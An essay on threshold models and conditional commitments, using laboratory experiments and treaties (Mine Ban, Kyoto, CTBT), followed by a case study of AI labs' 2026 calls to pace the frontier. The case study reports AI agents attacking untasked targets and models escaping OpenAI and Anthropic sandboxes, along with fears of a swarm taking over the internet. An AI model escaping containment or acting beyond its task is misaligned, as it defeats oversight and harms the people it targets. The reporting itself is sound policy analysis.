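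The two designs differ in too many ways to say which difference matters. One had a fixed number of rounds and let participants choose among many levels of output, while the other had an uncertain ending and, in its main version, only two choices. Together, they leave open whether a small group has any advantage when its incentives match a large group's.

The number of firms matters less when they can communicate. *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* reports on markets with two, four and six firms. Without communication, pairs colluded more easily than larger groups, but the number of firms made no significant difference once they could exchange written messages. In markets where firms set prices instead of quantities, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that talking raised profits for any number of firms, and most in medium-sized industries. Free conversation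 seems to matter, because in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, nonbinding price announcements helped only pairs of identical firms.

These experiments mostly measure a market's average restraint, not whether the last firm will join once the others have, which is where substitutes do the most damage. Five firms that can talk may well show more restraint on average than 50 that can't, yet still have one holdout.

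### Making it costly to stay out

Small changes to the five-firm example can bring in the last firm or give more firms a reason to stay out:

| Change to the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | Nobody, or any four |
| Three restraining firms are enough to avoid the disaster | Nobody, or any three |
| The disaster strikes unless all five restrain | Nobody, or all five |
| A lone outsider pays a penalty of more than 2 | Nobody, or all five |

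An easier goal produces more holdouts, because more firms can leave the work to others. Complete restraint is possible when every firm is pivotal, when a firm that stays out loses more than it gains, or when the firms meet repeatedly and can credibly threaten to retaliate. Complete restraint fails when the group can succeed without one member, that member benefits anyway, and the others would hurt themselves by punishing it. When all five firms are pivotal, their choices are complements again and the threshold model is correct here. Each firm has a threshold of 4, so either all five show restraint or none do.

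Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether groups of five would choose to change their game in this way. In each round, players handed in either a red card, which contributed to a public good, or a black one. In the ordinary game, a prisoner's dilemma, handing in a red card cost a player 5 points and gave all five players 2 points each. In the tipping game, players who handed in black got nothing from the others' red cards. There was also a costlier tipping game, in which each red card cost 7. The gain from contributing was then:

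| Other players contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Tipping game | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| Costlier tipping game | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |

Excluding noncontributors from the benefit makes the players' choices complements, meaning each player has more reason to contribute when others do. It also makes full cooperation an equilibrium, worth 10 points per player in the tipping game and 8 in the costlier one. Full cooperation would pay 10 in the ordinary game too, but there every player can do better by handing in black.

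The experiment used 300 students in Magdeburg, Germany. In the main version, groups voted by majority four times, each time choosing which game to play for the next five rounds. Twenty groups chose between the ordinary game and the cheaper tipping game. Eleven picked the tipping game at the first vote, and the other nine switched to it at the second and never went back.

Another 20 groups chose between the ordinary game and the costlier tipping game, and all began with the ordinary one. In that game, the share of players contributing fell from 62 percent in the first round to 5 percent in the last. Even so, about half the groups never switched. In the groups that did, everyone was soon contributing, and these groups earned more.

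Groups that had cooperated better in the ordinary game were less likely to leave it, so their partial success cost them money. Barrett and Dannenberg could not prove that the groups that stayed would have done better by switching, because those groups may have had more pessimistic members. But players who voted for the ordinary game earned more on average when the majority overruled them.

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same reluctance in the history of MARPOL. Governments spent more than 50 years trying to limit oil discharges directly, which was cheaper in theory but hard to monitor, before turning to equipment standards in the 1970s. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, used the tipping approach from the start by banning trade in the restricted chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set emission limits without any agreed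 way to enforce them. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and Japan declined to take part in its second phase.

Complements do not guarantee that anybody joins, because a tipping game still has an equilibrium in which nobody does. Public voting in the experiment helped players avoid that outcome, since a vote for the tipping game signaled an intention to contribute. In another 20 groups, players had to try both games before voting. Five of these groups failed to coordinate in the costlier tipping game, and none of the five ever voted to play it again. Trade penalties carry a similar risk. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that making trade cooperation depend on contributions to a public good produces, at best, a game in which players may end up at the wrong equilibrium. In their experiment, the link helped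 some groups and hurt others, depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the public good.

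## When thresholds are announced and bargained over

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could show one another their intentions through a vote. People in a crowd have no such means, so threshold models treat each person's threshold as private, and observers can only infer it from behavior. A handful of governments or companies can announce their conditions, offer one another something in return, and sign a contract. The threshold an actor announces may differ from its real one, and negotiation can change both.

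### Reasons to misstate a threshold

An experimental game in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) shows why an actor might exaggerate. Five players each have 10 points to keep or invest in a common project. Every investment pays 6 points to each player, including the investor.

| Others investing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from investing | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
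| Points from keeping the 10 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 |

A player always earns 4 more by keeping the points than by investing them, so without an agreement self-interested players never invest, and each ends up with 10. But a player who agrees to invest alongside just one other earns 12 instead of 10. If the players could make binding deals, each one's honest threshold would therefore be one other investor.

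Suppose two of five players say they are willing to invest without the other three. They may end up investing alone and earning 12 points each, while the other three earn 22 each. If the two instead claim a threshold of 4, meaning that they will invest only if all four other players do, the other three can no longer profit from staying out. Each player earns 30 if everyone invests and 10 if nobody does, so the claim may raise the two players' earnings from 12 to 30.

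The exaggeration is risky because one of the five may really be unwilling to invest on any terms. The other four then earn 10 each, when they could have earned 24 each by demanding only three partners. A player may also pretend to be unwilling, since the outsider to a group of four earns 34, and the others can't easily tell pretense from real refusal.

An actor can misstate its threshold in the other direction too. A government that does not want to act can promise to do so once all its rivals have, if it is confident that one of them never will. It then sounds cooperative without expecting to have to act. An announced threshold is therefore weak evidence of the real one unless something binds the actor to it. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts Thomas Schelling's related point from 1956 that a player in a bargain can gain from an irreversible commitment, and that making a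 threat requires committing to a conditional choice.

### Joining without an instigator

Greece signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 but did not ratify it, and neighboring Turkey did not sign. If each was willing to give up its mines only once the other had, both had a threshold of 1, and in a threshold model neither would ever have moved. In April 2001 their foreign ministers announced a plan under which neither country had to go first. Greece would start to ratify while Turkey started to accede, and they would deposit the final documents simultaneously, as Turkey (2001) told a meeting on the treaty in Geneva. They did so on September 25, 2003, according to the *Disarmament* page of the Permanent Mission of Greece in Geneva.

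Reischmann's experiment tested a rule that does the same for a larger group. Each player names the number of others who must invest before he or she will, from 0 to 4, or names 5 to refuse outright. A computer then finds the largest group in which every member's condition holds, and those players invest. In a group of k, each member has k − 1 partners, so the size of the group is:

K = the largest k for which at least k players have thresholds of k − 1 or less

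If all five players name 4, then K is 5 and everyone invests. In a threshold model with the same five thresholds, no one invests, because there is no instigator.

A joint commitment has to work only at the final level of participation, so gaps between thresholds at lower levels don't stop it as they would a cascade. On the graph of F(x), a cascade that starts from zero stops at the lowest point where the curve meets the diagonal, while a joint commitment takes the group straight to the highest such point.

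This makes a large difference among five actors. In the earlier example of one instigator and four others with Beta(2,2) thresholds, a cascade reached everyone 16 percent of the time. A joint commitment would include everyone 64.5 percent of the time, which is the chance that none of the four has a threshold too high to satisfy. With five such actors and no instigator, a cascade could never start, but a joint commitment would bring in all five 58 percent of the time. These figures assume that all actors state their thresholds honestly and that none becomes less willing to join as more others do.

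Assurance contracts apply this principle to money. Each pledge binds only if the total reaches a stated level, as in a crowdfunding campaign that charges backers only if it meets its target. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment, unlike an unconditional one, is enough to overcome a prisoner's dilemma. It adds that conditional commitments are usually much harder for an actor to make on its own, probably because the actor has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behavior.

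### Conditional offers in the laboratory

Under Reischmann's rule, a group can get stuck with too few investors. If three players each demand two partners and the other two refuse, no player can gain by changing only their own offer. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) therefore studies what happens when players repeat the game and revise their offers. It considers players who avoid any offer that could leave them contributing and worse off than they are now.

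Either of the two players who refused can safely offer to invest if all four others do. One such offer changes nothing, but once both have made it, all five invest and everyone gains. Reischmann and Oechssler proved that groups of such players can settle only on outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In this game, those outcomes have four or five investors. A group may stop at four because the outsider earns 34 and would earn only 30 by joining. Conditional offers thus prevent a general failure to invest, but they don't remove the reward for being the one who stays out.

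In the experiment, 195 people in Heidelberg, most of them students, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Some groups could make conditional offers, and the others could only choose whether to invest. In one version, everyone knew that all five players benefited from the project. In the other, each player had a 20 percent chance of gaining nothing from it, and nobody knew which of the others would benefit.

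| Share investing in the last ten rounds | Conditional offers | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 93% | 60% |
| Some may not benefit (counting only those who do) | 81% | 53% |

When everyone benefited, all the groups with conditional offers had four or five investors in each of the last four rounds. In the version with hidden benefits, if four players each demand three partners and one withdraws, the conditions of the other three fail and all investment stops. The player who withdrew then earns 10 instead of 24. Some players withdrew anyway, and cooperation in their groups collapsed near the end. Reischmann could explain this only as a mistake caused by the more complicated setting.

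The theory predicted the groups' final results better than it predicted the offers that led to them. Fourteen of the 20 groups with conditional offers settled on a stable result, and the theory allows all 14 of those results. But only about half of the offers were as cautious as the theory assumes.

Unlike governments and companies, these groups also had the advantage of a computer that checked every condition and carried out every promise. Players therefore could not break their word, though they could still make foolish offers.

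### Treaties that wait for enough members

Governments use a similar device in treaties. A minimum participation clause leaves every party free of its obligations until a stated number or set of parties has joined. Almost all environmental treaties have one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Three well-known treaties show how much depends on the wording:

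| Treaty | What has to happen first | Who could block it alone | Opened for signature | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 40 states ratify | Nobody | December 1997 | March 1999 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties ratify, including industrialized countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Russia, once the United States stayed out | March 1998 | February 2005 |
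| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states ratify | Any of the 44 | September 1996 | Not in force |

The Mine Ban Treaty's clause is the closest to an ordinary threshold, because it counts states regardless of which they are. San Marino and the Pacific island of Niue counted for as much as France and Germany. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, a Dutch treaty record, shows that the treaty had the 40 ratifications it needed within ten months. No government could delay it, but the clause also gave the United States, Russia and China no reason to join, and none of them has.

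The Kyoto Protocol's clause, which the United Nations Treaty Collection reproduces, weighted industrialized countries by their emissions. The United States had 36.1 percent of the relevant total, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Australia 2.1. When the United States and Australia declined to ratify, the remaining countries had 61.8 percent between them, only 6.8 points more than the protocol needed. Russia and Japan could therefore each block it, as could Germany, which had 7.4 percent according to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC 2010). Germany and Japan ratified within a few days of each other in 2002, leaving Russia as the only country that could still block the protocol alone.

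By waiting to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Russia kept the bargaining power that Germany and Japan gave up when they ratified. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that this would help the protocol's prospects. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect 90 days later. A weighted ratification clause doesn't settle in advance which countries will be pivotal, since that also depends on who drops out and who commits early.

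The test ban treaty names its pivotal actors. It will take effect 180 days after all 44 states on a list ratify it, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network. The listed states are those that had nuclear power or research reactors when governments negotiated the treaty.

By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July, as the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced. But only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify it have done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Indonesia was the last of the 44 to ratify, in 2012, and Russia, still a signatory, revoked its ratification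 in 2023, as Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* notes. Tonga and 143 other ratifying states are not among the 44, so their ratifications bring the treaty no closer to taking effect.

Naming a state can even give it a reason to refuse. India would not support the draft in 1996, partly because of the clause itself. The UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty* reports that India considered the provision unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. India also objected that the treaty set no deadline for the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons. Its consent was necessary both for consensus on the draft and for the treaty to take effect, so it could block the treaty at either stage. The negotiators got around the lack of consensus by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it without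 India's agreement, but the treaty still cannot take effect without India's consent.

### Choosing how many to require

*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) explains why countries tempted to free-ride accept a clause that makes free-riding harder. In its model, countries choose the minimum participation level as well as whether to sign. They end up with a binding minimum and a treaty that covers only some of them.

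The five firms from the previous section, which avoid a disaster if at least four of them show restraint, illustrate what the countries are weighing. Under a contract that takes effect only when all five sign, each firm earns 7 if they all sign and nothing otherwise, so no firm gains by holding out. If the contract requires only four signatures, four firms sign and earn 6 each, while the fifth stays out and earns 9. A firm equally likely to be any of the five can expect 6.6 under this rule, so all five should vote for the stricter one, provided they are sure everyone will sign.

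A little more doubt would change that. Suppose there is a chance q that one of the other firms will refuse whatever the terms. A willing firm then expects 7(1 − q) under the rule of five and 6.6(1 − q) + 6q under the rule of four. The rule of four is better once q exceeds about 6 percent, because requiring all five firms gains only 0.4 if everyone is willing and loses 6 if one refuses.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* tested such choices in experiments. In its model, players vote on the membership requirement, choose the size that is best for the group, and then form an agreement of that size. In the experiments, the requirement was highly effective. That is good evidence that people can choose a sensible minimum when they know what everyone stands to gain. Governments negotiating a treaty have to guess at those gains and can set the minimum too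 high, as happened with the 44-state list.

### What a conditional promise depends on

Conditional commitments solve the problem of who goes first but create others, beginning with what counts as acting. "We will cut if you cut" settles little until both sides agree on how much to cut, by when and from what starting point. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets countries attach conditions to their pledges. But *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) found that very few do, and that most of those conditions are too vague or too hard to compare to have much effect. It proposes a mechanism that would match precise conditional pledges automatically.

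The actors also have to reveal their conditions, which may expose how much they are willing to concede. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) gives this as one reason conditional commitments may be impractical, and warns that separately written commitments can be incompatible.

Verification matters more for a conditional promise than for an unconditional one, because a mistake about what others are doing can end cooperation that everyone wanted to continue. Nuclear testing now presents this risk. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, says that the seismic data are inconclusive. Short-notice inspections of the site might help, but the test ban treaty allows them only once it is in force. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing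 "on an equal basis" with other countries. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that China and Russia deny testing. Trump's threat also sets a threshold, which a false accusation could appear to meet.

A promise also has to last. In Reischmann's experiment, the computer checked everyone's conditions again in every round, but a minimum participation clause usually applies only once. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty doesn't end just because withdrawals leave it with fewer members than it needed to take effect. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on June 27, 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland and Poland followed that summer. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, according to Verdragenbank's dates, and the treaty continued to bind the remaining members. A state that had joined only because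 its neighbors did would have had to withdraw as well to end its own obligations. The Baltic states' shared date suggests that actors can coordinate to leave an agreement as easily as to join one.

The hardest case is when a required party refuses. If the five firms have agreed that nobody restrains unless everybody does, and one refuses, the other four would do better to drop the rule and go on without that firm, just as they would after a breach in the repeated game. So the rule deters bluffing only if the others cannot easily change it, but then a sincere refusal leaves all five with the disaster. Older experiments found a similar drawback. Reischmann recounts that Vernon Smith tested an auction for funding a shared good in which the result took effect only if everyone accepted it. The auction raised more than free-riding would have, but once Smith counted the failures to agree, it did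 no significantly better than the alternatives. Banks and colleagues later found that requiring unanimity seemed to lower contributions overall.

Supporters of the test ban have carried out as much of it as they can. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations, even though the treaty had no legal force. No state is openly violating the ban, according to the Arms Control Association, and the leading nuclear powers have refrained from declared tests for decades. States have therefore shown restraint without the nine missing ratifications. But a CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025) paper, from a meeting held to promote ratification, cautions that voluntary moratoria are neither permanent nor legally binding. Each government can still end its moratorium whenever it decides that the others have broken theirs.

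## A test case: AI labs and the call to slow down in 2026

No treaty obliges the frontier labs to slow down together, so each has to judge its rivals' intentions from their statements and conduct. Within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, 2026, leaders of four competing labs called for a slower pace. From outside, this looked like a cascade. The labs' earlier statements and their conduct over the next twelve weeks give some idea of whether it was one.

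### Nine hours on a Saturday

At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging labs to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its own successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

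Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because the law makes some kinds of coordination between competitors difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training.

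According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, replied at about 11 a.m. that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that labs need to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct and the details needed working through. In the words Berkowitz quoted, none of the three said how much their own company would slow down.

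### Influence or the same pressures

The labs may have been responding to the same outside pressures rather than to one another, like Granovetter's people opening umbrellas in the rain. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI's threat to humanity (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Congressional elections were less than eight weeks away. Legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

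Most of the labs had also been moving toward this position for months. In June Anthropic called on labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another signer, Stephanie Chan, pointed out that Hassabis had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

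OpenAI had gone further. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running models safely. Three days before Amodei's essay, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On September 11, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that Pachocki wanted slower development, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. In an interview that day, published on September 12, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

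OpenAI therefore needed little encouragement from Amodei to give its endorsement, and Hassabis may not have needed much either. Musk is more likely to have been influenced, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls and changed course within about an hour of the essay. But he may have been responding to its arguments, or to the mood in Washington, rather than to another lab speaking out.

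The essay did determine when the others spoke and how they put it. All three mentioned Amodei by name, and agreeing with an existing text is easier than writing one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing the July statement. He thought it would help establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate, meaning that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it. Most likely, outside pressure made the labs ready to speak and the essay gave them an occasion.

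Messages or drafts written before 10 a.m. on Saturday could overturn that account. They might show that a lab had planned its own announcement anyway, or had decided to stay silent until it saw the essay. They might also show that the leaders had already reached an agreement among themselves and announced it in stages that day.

The labs' later conduct is easier to observe. A lab that responds to outside pressure should act when something happens to it or to the whole industry, while one that responds to its rivals should act soon after one of them does, and in a similar way.

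### Cheap words and costlier acts

Endorsing an essay requires almost nothing of a company. Late that Saturday David Sacks, a former Trump administration official with a large following in Silicon Valley, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the call to slow down was an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. That was a reasonable test, and both labs later took steps that involved some sacrifice.

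One step was to let outside evaluators into the labs. Within four days of the essay, ABC News reported that Altman had called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In mid-November, OpenAI named four outside organizations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both labs kept some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

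OpenAI's promise clearly followed Anthropic's. Its reasons for keeping the promise are harder to identify, because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence was announced on September 29, after the promise was made but before it was kept. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. A lab that admitted evaluators in November may have been responding to the government as much as to Anthropic.

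On September 25 OpenAI announced that it, too, had paused the training and evaluation of its newest generation of models and would not run them with access to tools. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that this was the company's second such pause in three months and that it did not affect ChatGPT or the company's services for developers. Three days later OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

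Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mentioned the pause again on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it had come "at a real competitive cost", a phrase Constantin quotes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than that suggests, because the company was short of computing capacity. Earlier in September, Siddiqui reported, heavy use of OpenAI's Astra model had led the company to stop taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Hardware no longer training models could presumably serve customers instead.

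Both of OpenAI's pauses look like responses to its own incidents rather than to a rival. Each came after an AI system had escaped from an OpenAI sandbox, and the August pause came before Amodei's essay. Anthropic reacted to its own incidents too. After a review in July and August found three escapes during security tests, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended nonessential training, 北京商报 reports.

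On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. He described the delay as a precaution and not a response to any particular incident, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. That wait could lengthen over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

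Fourteen days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes the gap and adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors evidently weren't alarmed, though share prices move for many reasons. Olle Häggström had earlier likened the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85.

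The clearest example of one lab following another involved figures on how well models predict text, a measure of pretraining progress that labs seldom share. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent, and linked there to Amodei's essay. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published the same kind of figures for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

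| Step | First to take it | Next | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a slower pace | Anthropic | SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1 to 9 hours |
| Promising to admit evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Less than 4 days |
| Naming the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI | About a month |
| Publishing pretraining data | OpenAI | Anthropic | 12 days |
| Holding back frontier training | OpenAI | Anthropic, for reasons of its own | About 3 months |

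As the steps became more demanding, fewer labs took them, and the links between one lab's action and the next weakened. All four labs endorsed a slower pace, but every later step in the table came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Amodei argues that recruitment helps spread one lab's safety measures to others. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, some safety measures are strategic complements even between fierce competitors. But this is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures to support it. Public comparison may have similar effects. When Pachocki published OpenAI's data, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked him and added that Anthropic had shared less. Mowshowitz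 reproduces the exchange in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's figures appeared within two weeks.

### What each lab is waiting for

If the labs had thresholds in Granovetter's sense, each would be waiting for some number of others. None of the conditions they stated in public takes that form:

| Lab | What it might do | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit evaluators | None |
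| Anthropic | Slow down further | Coordination with other labs in democracies, government support, and a lead over Chinese projects |
| OpenAI | Resume training after the September pause | Confidence that it has additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | Go beyond a capability limit | Evidence of enough safeguards, under limits that all labs share |
| Google DeepMind | Follow the direction of Amodei's essay | The details "need working through" |

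Musk's reply contained no condition, or at least Berkowitz quotes none.

OpenAI's Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, as Stanciuc recalls in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Yet he and Brockman argued in November that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. These positions can both be true if a lab will hold back an unsafe model whatever its rivals do, but will give up further progress only if they do the same. An outsider would need to know which kind of restraint OpenAI was offering to predict whether a rival's refusal would change its mind.

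The companies' published safety policies also include conditions under which a lab may relax its safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer, stating that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether organizations across the field adopted similar ones.

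Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Under OpenAI's clause, one reckless developer could be enough to release OpenAI from a requirement, even if every other lab kept its safeguards. Google DeepMind's wording refers to the field as a whole and could depend more on how many labs keep their safeguards. Both policies allow the companies to loosen their safeguards but do not require it, so a rival's conduct would not determine what either company did next.

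Anthropic's condition about government support may take a long time to satisfy. The White House has not wanted American companies to lose their edge over China, and ABC News lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. In his second essay, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and the pace of frontier development. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

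### The rival that did not join

Anthropic's last condition concerns China, which took no part in the events of September. According to Berkowitz, nobody there was having a similar change of heart. Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, projects that had not slowed would overtake them. This condition is a set-based threshold in which China is the one essential member, so a fifth or sixth American lab could not take its place.

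The condition also limits how far a slowdown can go. Suppose American labs are L months ahead and slow to a fraction p of their former speed, while Chinese projects continue at what used to be the American pace. The lead then lasts:

L / (1 − p) months

If American labs had a six-month lead, Chinese projects would catch up in a year if the labs worked at half speed, or in six months if they stopped completely. Either way, the American labs would reach any given capability only six months later than they otherwise would have. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. By this arithmetic, a delay that long would require a lead of a year or two, or something that also slows Chinese projects. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls, which could help slow them.

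The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a different conclusion from the same constraint. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

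Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe and about how China would respond to American restraint. Lifland hopes that a pause would make China more willing to hold back, which would make the two countries' choices complements. Amodei fears that China would use the time to get ahead. There is little evidence either way, since the United States hasn't tried a pause. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but sharing incident reports is much easier than agreeing on a pace because it doesn't require either side to give up any progress.

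It is also unclear how anyone would measure the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities count, how far ahead a country must be and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy or alliances. In an earlier policy paper, Anthropic ranked the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI among the greatest threats. But a company that sets a condition based on the size of the lead can always judge the lead too small to risk, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was bluffing.

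### How would anyone know that a lab had slowed?

American labs would have a similar measurement problem among themselves, so Pachocki's data mattered. He proposed that every developer promise to stay within common limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −log p, so a probability of one-half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one-quarter gives 1.39. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Mowshowitz describes the proposed measure as the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

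Under Pachocki's proposal, a limit would stay in place until labs understood their models' behavior well enough and had better tools for monitoring them. The labs would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. A lab would then know what its rivals had promised, which it can't learn from a statement like "we should slow down."

Kaplan was eager to collaborate on shared measures but saw three problems with this one. A model's loss depends only on pretraining, so it misses much of what makes models capable, particularly reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants. Labs could easily game the measure. And a limit on loss would encourage them to shift effort to reinforcement learning.

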